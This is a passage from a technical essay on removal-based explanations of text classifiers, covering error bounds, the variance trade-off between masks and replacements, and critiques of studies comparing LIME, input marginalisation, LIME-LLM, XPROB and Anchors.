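Shapley values have the same limit for a simpler reason. Each one is an average of differences between two masked predictions, and each difference can be off by at most $2\epsilon$. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a general version by writing an explanation as a matrix multiplied by the list of all masked predictions. For Shapley values and several related scores, the absolute entries in each row of the matrix add up to 2, which gives the $2\epsilon$ limit. The paper gives no general figure for LIME, because its weighting is hard to analyse.

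The gap between two of LIME's coefficients also moves by at most $2\epsilon$, because it is a difference of two averages. If every masked prediction is accurate to within 0.05, two words whose coefficients differ by more than 0.10 keep their order, apart from sampling error. For a truncated sum over replacements, $\epsilon$ is at most the discarded probability. More generally, if a language model assigns a share $\tau$ of its probability to the wrong fillings, the expected prediction is off by at most $\tau$, and a coefficient by at most $2\tau$.

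All the words can't be off by $2\epsilon$ at once. Lin and colleagues bound the length of the whole error vector (the square root of the sum of squared errors) by $2\sqrt d$ times the largest error in a masked prediction, or 11 times for 30 words. For LIME a much smaller bound holds. A fitted line can't vary more than the quantity it fits, and with the variance of 1/4 and covariance of 1/12 found earlier, this means

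$$\tfrac16\sum_j(\beta^e_j)^2 + \tfrac1{12}\Big(\sum_j\beta^e_j\Big)^2 \;\le\; \text{mean squared error of the masked predictions}.$$

The length of the error vector is therefore at most $\sqrt6 \approx 2.4$ times the root-mean-square error. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05, the vector's length is at most 0.12. If the error were spread evenly over 30 words, each coefficient would be off by about 0.02. An error that falls mostly on one word could change the ranking far more.

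### Noise from random replacements

So far, the error has been the same every time LIME draws a given mask. If the analyst fills the gaps with randomly drawn words, the error varies between draws. If the fillings are drawn with the correct probabilities, the error averages to zero for each mask, so it increases the sampling variance but doesn't change the limit coefficients.

The analyst then has to decide how to spend the model calls. One option is to draw many masks and fill each once. Another is to draw fewer masks and average several fillings of each, which gives a better estimate of every masked prediction. Let $m$ be the number of masks and $k$ the number of replacements (complete fillings) per mask. Let $B$ be the variance of the exact masked predictions between masks, and $W$ the average variance between fillings of the same mask. By the law of total variance, the average of all $mk$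 predictions has variance

$$\frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}.$$

The same split appears wherever one random average is nested inside another. *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (2026) uses it in structural engineering and shows that the nested average is unbiased.

For a fixed number of calls $N = mk$, the second term is $W/N$ whatever $k$ is. The first is $Bk/N$, which grows with $k$. One replacement per mask is therefore best. With $B = 0.04$, $W = 0.02$ and 1,000 calls:

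| Replacements per mask | Masks | Between-mask part | Within-mask part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.00006 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 0.00010 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00020 | 0.00002 | 0.00022 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00040 | 0.00002 | 0.00042 |

For the same number of model calls, using ten replacements per mask gives seven times the variance of using one. The analyst would need 7,000 calls with ten replacements per mask to match the precision of 1,000 calls with one.

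For a LIME coefficient, the between-mask part comes from the misfit of the linear model, since the regression accounts for the rest of the variation between masks. The variance formula for a large bandwidth becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_j) \approx \frac{6}{m}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{W}{k}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared residual of the exact masked predictions. With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and $W = 0.02$, 1,000 calls give a standard error of 0.019 for $k=1$ and 0.050 for $k=10$. If the exact predictions were a plain sum of word effects, $\sigma^2$ would be zero and every choice of $k$ would do equally well. But the coefficients would no longer be free of sampling variance, as they are when LIME fits such a model without replacement noise.

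At LIME's default of 5,000 masks, the noise from single replacements raises the standard error in this example only from 0.007 to 0.0085. A fixed filler avoids that increase, but if it makes the prediction 0.05 too low whenever a particular word is missing, that word's coefficient is 0.05 too high in every run.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested single samples in a related problem. They trained a network to predict Shapley values for an agent that plays the code-breaking game Mastermind. The training targets were the agent's expected action probabilities when it knows only some features of the board. They first used a second network to estimate these expectations, and its errors carried over into the Shapley values. They then replaced each estimate with the agent's action probability in one random board state that matched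 the known features.

They proved that the ideal result of training stays the same. In a version of the game with 8 features and 53 states, single samples matched the accuracy of exact expectations and halved the total training time. But this is only one small game, and drawing from the right distribution is easy with 53 states. For text, any errors in the language model's probabilities would remain as bias.

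A recent bound keeps the fixed error and the sampling error apart. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, rank the sentences in a set of retrieved documents by Shapley values, using a small network to score sets of sentences. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the network is never off by more than $\epsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimates for all $n$ sentences are within

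$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}} + 2\epsilon$$

of the true Shapley values, where $M$ is the number of random orderings. The first term shrinks as the number of orderings grows, and the second doesn't. For ten sentences and 95% confidence, the first term is 0.49 at 50 orderings, the number Chen and colleagues use. It takes about 1,200 orderings to bring it down to 0.10, the size of the second term when $\epsilon$ is 0.05.

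Noise from random replacements averages out over many masks, so it doesn't belong in the $2\epsilon$ term. For "The film was ___ ___", filling the blanks with "very bad" gave a prediction of 0.05, while the correct average was 0.67. Treating that difference of 0.62 as a fixed error would add 1.24 to the bound, which is more than the whole range of a probability.

### When several replacements are worth their cost

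Spreading the calls over more masks helps only until every possible mask is in use. A text of ten distinct words has 1,023 possible removed sets, so an analyst with 5,000 calls can use them all and weight each by its exact probability. This removes the between-mask variance, and the only way to reduce the remaining noise is to average about five replacements for each set. Lin and colleagues took this approach with a table of wines with 11 features, computing the explanations from all 2,048 feature sets with 250 samples for each average. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) can also average several samples for each feature set. A score for a single word, such as Harbecke and Alt's, involves only one mask, so their 100 draws per word make sense.

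Cost can also favor several replacements, if one expensive computation serves all of them. Suppose preparing a mask costs $c_1$ and each replacement, including the classifier call, costs $c_2$. For a fixed total cost, the variance is smallest at

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_1}{c_2}} .$$

With the variances in the table, preparing a mask would have to take 8 times as much compute as a replacement to justify two replacements per mask, and 200 times as much to justify ten. When only one word is missing, a single run of BERT gives the probabilities for all the candidates, so more replacements for the same mask need no further BERT runs. But when BERT fills many gaps in sequence, each new replacement repeats almost all of the BERT runs. Those runs count toward $c_2$, so one replacement per mask is usually still best, however slow the filling is.

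An analyst can estimate $W$ without bias by filling each of a few hundred masks twice and taking half the average squared difference between each mask's two predictions.

Single replacements fail when the analyst converts each average to log-odds before fitting the line, because the conversion turns noise into bias. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that applying any strictly convex or concave function to a noisy estimate biases the result. The log-odds function is convex for probabilities above 0.5 and concave below, so the bias tends to push the estimated log-odds away from zero.

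Suppose two equally likely replacements give predictions of 0.99 and 0.81. Their average is 0.90, which has log-odds of 3.17 (in base 2, as before). With one replacement per mask, the log-odds are 6.63 half the time and 2.09 the other half, for an average of 4.36. With ten replacements, the average is 3.24. More masks would not help, because each mask has its own bias, and the regression passes the part that depends on the missing words on to the explanation. The analyst can either use enough replacements per mask to make the bias small or explain the average log-odds instead of the log-odds of the average. With the second option, one replacement per mask is unbiased again, but the target for this mask is 4.36 instead of 3.17.

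## Whether a closer approximation gives a better explanation

Reducing the error in LIME's masked predictions is worth the extra computation only if it gives the user a better explanation. Most of the evidence comes from scores for single words, starting with tests of input marginalisation, which averages the prediction over BERT's candidates for a masked word.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. They replaced the highest-scoring words of each review one at a time until they had replaced a fifth of the words, and tracked the classifier's probability for its original prediction. If the scores identify the right words, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. Over 700 sentences, the average area was 0.4972 for input marginalisation, 0.5170 when they scored words by swapping in the unknown-word token, and 0.5284 when they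 used the padding token.

They also used SST-2's sentiment tags for individual words. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average with input marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token. Of the words tagged positive, 72% were among a review's ten highest-scoring words with input marginalisation, against 64% with the padding token.

These two comparisons are weaker than they look. Input marginalisation gives predictable words low scores regardless of how the classifier uses them, so a low average for neutral words doesn't show that the method identifies neutral words. An SST-2 review has about 20 words, so ten words picked at random would include about half of the positive ones.

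### Each method wins its own test

The main test has a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues filled the gaps with words drawn from BERT, which input marginalisation also uses to compute its scores. Pham and colleagues suspected that this favoured input marginalisation. They added a simple method that scores each word by deleting it, which Kim and colleagues had left out. They ran the test in two ways, either deleting the highest-scoring words or replacing each with BERT's most likely word. The next table gives the areas for SST-2 and for e-SNLI, the logical inference test. Lower areas are better.

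| How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, refilled by BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, deleted | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, refilled by BERT | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, deleted | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

On both datasets, input marginalisation was the best method when the test refilled the gaps and the worst when it deleted the words. The same reversal appeared on SST-2 when RoBERTa, rather than BERT, supplied the replacement words. Even on the test that refills the gaps, input marginalisation beat the padding token on SST-2 by only 0.005, compared with 0.031 in the original paper.

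The advantage follows from how the methods choose their top word. Deletion gives word $i$ the score $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. Its top word is the one whose deletion lowers the prediction most, so no other method can do better on the first step of a deletion test. Input marginalisation ranks words by their expected prediction after refilling, so it has the same advantage, on average, when the test draws replacements from the same distribution. (Converting to log-odds doesn't change the order.) The guarantee covers only the first word, but a test that removes a fifth of a 20-word review removes four, and the effect of removing a later word can depend on which words are already gone.

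"Not bad overall" shows how both methods can win. With the invented numbers used earlier, and leaving "overall" aside, the classifier's output falls from 0.85 to these values:

| Word removed | Output after deletion | Expected output after refilling |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| bad | 0.40 | 0.515 |

For the same classifier, deletion ranks "not" first and input marginalisation ranks "bad" first. The first ranking does better on a deletion test, and the second does better on a refilling test.

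Pham and colleagues point out that the same bias can affect related measures such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction when the words in the explanation are removed. Sufficiency compares the original prediction with the prediction from those words alone.

The bias doesn't decide every comparison. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) tests two versions of its method, FRED, which scores a word by how far the average prediction falls in texts that lack it. One version replaces missing words with a fixed token. The other replaces them with random words of the same part of speech and, where the original word has a sentiment, the opposite sentiment. The test also used the fixed token. For a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB reviews, the area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.204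 for the fixed-token version and 0.328 for the random-word version. But for a random forest that classified tweets, the random-word version did slightly better, at 0.149 against 0.156.

### The same problem with large language models

The way a test removes words can change its result, even for explanation methods that don't remove words themselves. *ICE* (2026) evaluates attention-based and gradient-based explanations of language models. It runs each test twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with retrieved text, and reports win rates, where a higher rate means a more faithful explanation.

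For Llama 3.2 on a logical inference task, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with retrieved text, while the win rate for gradients was higher with retrieved text. On long film reviews, win rates were usually higher with retrieved text. One of Llama 3.2's, for example, was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with retrieved text. *ICE* suggests that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged input, while retrieved text keeps the review at its natural length.

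Neither attention nor gradients gained an advantage by removing words the same way as the test. The changes therefore suggest that deleting words and refilling them measure different things about a model, and that the difference depends on the text's length.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares explanation methods on six models and seven prompts, recommends testing all methods with identical perturbations. This is necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient. Pham and colleagues used the same deletion test for every method, and the method that scored words by deletion still had an advantage.

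### Retraining and randomised classifiers

Pham and colleagues therefore used four more tests, two of which involve retraining the classifier. Across all six tests, they found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deletion. For the retraining tests, they removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of the words from every SST-2 review, in both the training data and the evaluation data, then trained five new classifiers on the altered reviews. Because these classifiers were trained on texts with missing words, low accuracy should mean that the removed words were informative, not that the input was unlike the training data.

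Removing 10% of the words, chosen by deletion score, lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6%. Choosing them by input marginalisation lowered it to 76.2%, and choosing them at random lowered it only to 89.2%. The difference between deletion and input marginalisation was statistically significant ($p = 0.037$), but it was the only significant result among six comparisons, which included repeats by Pham and colleagues with BERT refilling the gaps. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one $p$-value this small would be about 20%, so the retraining results are best read as a tie.

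Pham and colleagues also tested whether the explanation depends on the classifier at all. They gave the classifier's last layer random weights and measured how much the word scores changed. On SST-2, 71% of the scores changed sign with deletion and 62% with input marginalisation. Pham and colleagues count more changes as better, but that is doubtful, because half the scores would change sign if the new ones were unrelated to the old ones and equally likely to be positive or negative.

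The size of the changes is better evidence. Randomising the weights changed the scores on e-SNLI by an average of 0.26 with deletion and 0.16 with input marginalisation, although the two methods' scores had the same average size, 0.15, beforehand. The difference may arise because input marginalisation limits the scores of predictable words.

### Agreement with people

Pham and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had marked as important. They turned each explanation into a set of highlighted words using the cut-off that worked best for that method. They then calculated precision (the share of highlighted words that people had also marked), recall (the share of marked words that the method highlighted) and F1, which combines the two.

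| Dataset | Method | Share of words highlighted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletion | 40% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | Input marginalisation | 30% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| e-SNLI | Input marginalisation | 14% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| MultiRC | Deletion | 27% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| MultiRC | Input marginalisation | 6% | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

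The e-SNLI rows use only words that at least three annotators marked. Deletion has the higher F1 on all three datasets. On film reviews, though, input marginalisation highlighted fewer words and had higher precision. The clearest result in deletion's favour is on e-SNLI, where it highlighted fewer words and still had higher precision and recall.

The largest gap between the two methods, on the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, is the least informative. Annotators marked 16% of the words there, so highlighting words at random would give a precision of 0.16. One method highlighted 27% of the words and had an F1 of 0.23, compared with about 0.20 for highlighting that many at random. The other highlighted 6% and had an F1 of 0.09, about the same as random. Most of the gap therefore comes from how many words each method highlighted. The annotators also marked whole sentences, which penalises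 any method that highlights only a few words.

### One missing word and many

Deleting one word may be too small a change to cause much trouble. Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points the classifiers' accuracy fell when one word was missing and when LIME's random masks removed about half the words.

| Dataset | One word deleted | One word replaced by BERT | LIME's masked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
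| Film reviews | 3.5 | 2.2 | 16.4 |
| e-SNLI | 4.9 | 4.9 | 25.7 |
| MultiRC | 1.1 | 0.2 | 17.9 |

The losses were small when one word was deleted, which helps explain why replacing it with a more natural word brought no benefit. The comparison between deletion and replacement is not quite fair, though, because BERT often restores the original word, leaving the text unchanged.

LIME's masked texts cause a much larger loss of accuracy, both because half the information is gone and because the remaining fragments may confuse the classifier. The comparison doesn't include accuracy on the same texts with all the gaps refilled, which is needed to separate these two effects. The losses of 16 to 26 points leave room for improvement, but we can't tell from them how much accuracy better replacements could recover.

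Pham and colleagues tested such replacements by explaining SST-2 predictions with ordinary LIME and with a version in which BERT's most likely word fills each gap. Both used 1,000 masked texts per review. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers retrained without the highest-scoring words, where lower accuracy is better, and includes the two single-word methods for comparison.

| Method | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted | 10% refilled | 20% refilled | 30% refilled |
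|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 75.5 | 75.3 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 70.6 |
| LIME with BERT | 74.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| Single-word deletion | 74.6 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| Input marginalisation | 76.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 67.7 |

LIME with BERT beat ordinary LIME in all six columns, and in three more comparisons where a BERT model trained further on film reviews refilled the gaps. Its average advantage across the nine comparisons was about three points. The advantage also held when the retraining test deleted words, so it can't be entirely due to LIME with BERT and the test removing words in the same way.

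The advantage may partly be an effect of retraining. With ordinary LIME, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.5% when the share of deleted words increased from 20% to 30%, although removing more information should make the task harder. This may be because deleting the most positive words from a positive review leaves its negative ones, which a new classifier can learn to treat as a sign of a positive review. An explanation that finds all the right words could then score worse than one that misses a few.

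LIME with BERT also didn't agree better with people than ordinary LIME did. Its F1 against human highlights was 0.557, compared with 0.568. Retraining and agreement with human highlights can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Single-word deletion had the lowest F1 of the three, at 0.534, but it beat ordinary LIME in every column of the retraining table.

Pham and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether a better approximation helps when they ran LIME with a BERT model trained further on film reviews. This model predicted missing words in reviews better than the original BERT, lowering the average cross-entropy from 3.50 to 3.29. F1 stayed at 0.557, and the retraining results were better in five of nine comparisons and worse in four. But both versions filled each gap with only the most likely word, so the experiment shows that a better language model didn't help this shortcut.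 It doesn't show whether a more accurate average would help LIME.

### LIME-LLM and a suspicious baseline

Mihaila and colleagues report much larger gains for LIME-LLM, their method that asks a large language model for one controlled refill per mask. They tested it only on agreement with people, using 50 texts from each of three datasets, SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). The classifiers were BERT models, and the test included only texts they had classified correctly.

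The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a word people marked gets a higher score than one they didn't. Random scores would give 0.5. The comparison included SHAP, which estimates Shapley values; integrated gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals; and LLiMe, which uses a language model to paraphrase the text freely.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
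| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 34% to 135% over LIME. However, LIME's scores on HateXplain and CoLA are far below chance, which is about 0.5, so its rankings were informative but tended to be backwards. Reversing them would give scores of 0.664 and 0.745, both better than LIME-LLM's.

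Mihaila and colleagues blame the broken texts that deletion produces, but SHAP also removes words, and it stayed above 0.5 on all three datasets. LIME may have explained the wrong class. By default, the LIME package explains class 1. In CoLA that class is "acceptable", but the test contained only unacceptable sentences. In the usual coding of HateXplain it is "normal", which the test excluded. The rankings for both datasets would then be reversed. In SST-2, class 1 is "positive" and half the test reviews were positive, so half the rankings would be reversed and the average would be close to 0.5. The three reported scores fit this pattern well, but the explanation remains a guess because Mihaila and colleagues had not yet released their code.

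The comparisons with the other methods don't depend on LIME's scores, but they have two other weaknesses. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5, LIME-LLM scored 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below integrated gradients on both. Mihaila and colleagues also refined the instructions for each dataset using example texts with marked words, which steers the method towards the kind of answer that scores well on the test.

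The paper is also unclear about how the human highlights were obtained. The main text says two people independently labelled the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences, but an appendix says they checked highlights that a language model had generated. If the appendix is right, a model from the same family as the one LIME-LLM uses may have influenced the reference answers.

LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per explanation. The experiment suggests that a language model can guide an explanation towards words people consider important, but it doesn't test whether the classifier depends on those words.

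### Building the texts from real reviews

*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) introduces XPROB, a method that avoids both deletion and neural language models. XPROB starts from real reviews that resemble the one being explained but belong to the opposite class. It inserts the words of the original review into them one by one, placing each where it best fits its neighbours, judged by word counts in 20,000 reviews. An inserted word can also replace existing words. XPROB keeps all the intermediate texts, up to about 400, and fits a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs for those texts.

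In the main test, Cai and colleagues edited each review according to its explanation and measured the fall in the classifier's confidence. The table gives the results for their BERT classifiers and includes XPROAX, an earlier method that generates texts with a neural network. A larger fall is better.

| Method | Fall in confidence, Amazon | Fall in confidence, Yelp | Seconds per explanation, Amazon |
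|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| XPROAX | 0.58 | 0.77 | 9.0 |
| XPROB | 0.58 | 0.76 | 1.0 |

The test masked words that supported the prediction and inserted words that opposed it according to the explanation. XPROB and XPROAX can suggest opposing words from other reviews, while LIME scores only the words already in the text. For a positive product review, XPROB suggested "ridiculous". Cai and colleagues acknowledge that these outside words make it easier to reverse a prediction, so the result doesn't show that XPROB scores the original words better than LIME does.

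A second test is fairer in this respect. Cai and colleagues built 200 groups of five similar restaurant reviews, each by putting one adjective and one noun into five sentence templates. The classifier's outputs hardly differed within a group, so a stable method should give the inserted words similar scores each time. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.082 with XPROB and 0.109 with LIME for adjectives, and 0.019 and 0.062 for nouns.

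XPROB's texts are not especially natural. One reads "desserts were the very bland", because the method uses only the words immediately next to each insertion. Its good results therefore can't come from fluent text alone. XPROB also samples texts between two classes, where a linear model has a clear change in the prediction to fit, instead of estimating the expectation over replacements, so its coefficients have a different target.

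### Anchors with BERT

Anchors explains a prediction with a short list of words that almost always preserve the predicted class if they stay in the text. It also relies on an expectation over masks. For each candidate list, it keeps those words, replaces each remaining word with probability one half, and estimates how often the class stays the same. It looks for the shortest list that reaches 95%. By default it replaces words with an unknown-word token, but it can use BERT instead.

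In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) tried the BERT option with a three-layer neural network on 50 short restaurant reviews. It ran ten times slower and produced longer lists. Lopardo and colleagues cite this experiment in their later paper on FRED, where they conclude that BERT brings "no significant advantage in explanations" and add that the refilled sentences were often still meaningless.

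The slowdown is clear, but the experiment provides little evidence about the quality of the explanations. It measured how well a formula based on the network's gradients predicted the words that Anchors would choose. The average Jaccard index between the predicted and chosen words was 0.83 with BERT, compared with 0.68 in the main experiment, which used the unknown-word token with the same kind of network and reviews. Longer lists overlap more by chance. In an 11-word review, the average length in this dataset, the expected Jaccard index is 0.13 for two random lists of two words and 0.31 for two random lists of five.

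The network was also unlikely to benefit from BERT. It used TF-IDF features, so it ignored word order, and replacing a word with the unknown-word token had the same effect as deleting it. A transformer that depends on word order could behave quite differently.

### Three questions behind the scores

These experiments mix three questions. Is the expected prediction estimated accurately? Is it the right expectation for what the user wants to know? And do people agree with the resulting explanation? The next table shows which tests can help answer each one.

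| Test | Accurate estimate? | Right expectation? | Agreement with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an exact sum or a very large sample | Yes | No | No |
| Deleting or refilling the top words | Only for methods with the same target | No | No |
| Retraining without the top words | No | Partly, for questions about the data | No |
| Randomising the classifier | No | Partly, for questions about the model | No |
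| Comparison with human highlights | No | No | Yes |

An estimate's accuracy can only be measured against a known answer. When one word is missing, the full sum over BERT's vocabulary gives that answer, if BERT's probabilities are right. None of the experiments above compares estimates with a known answer for texts with many missing words, where the comparison matters most for LIME. Researchers could make this comparison using artificial texts whose word probabilities are known, much as they use simulated tables to compare estimators for tabular data.

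Someone who wants to know how a classifier reacts to fragments should use deletion in both the explanation and the test. The test can then fairly compare a run of 500 masked texts with one of 5,000, because both runs estimate the expectation the user has chosen. It can't show that deletion is a better choice than refilling, because the test's own use of deletion biases that comparison.

Retraining and randomisation each address part of that choice. Retraining shows which words carry information about the label, but a new classifier may use words that the original ignored. Randomisation can reveal scores that don't respond to the classifier, but it can't establish that the remaining scores are correct.

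A more accurate explanation can even agree less with people's judgments. Suppose a faulty classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains the word "Friday". A correct explanation would give "Friday" a high score, although no reader would mark it as a sign of a good film. An explanation that highlighted "wonderful" instead would agree better with people but hide the fault.
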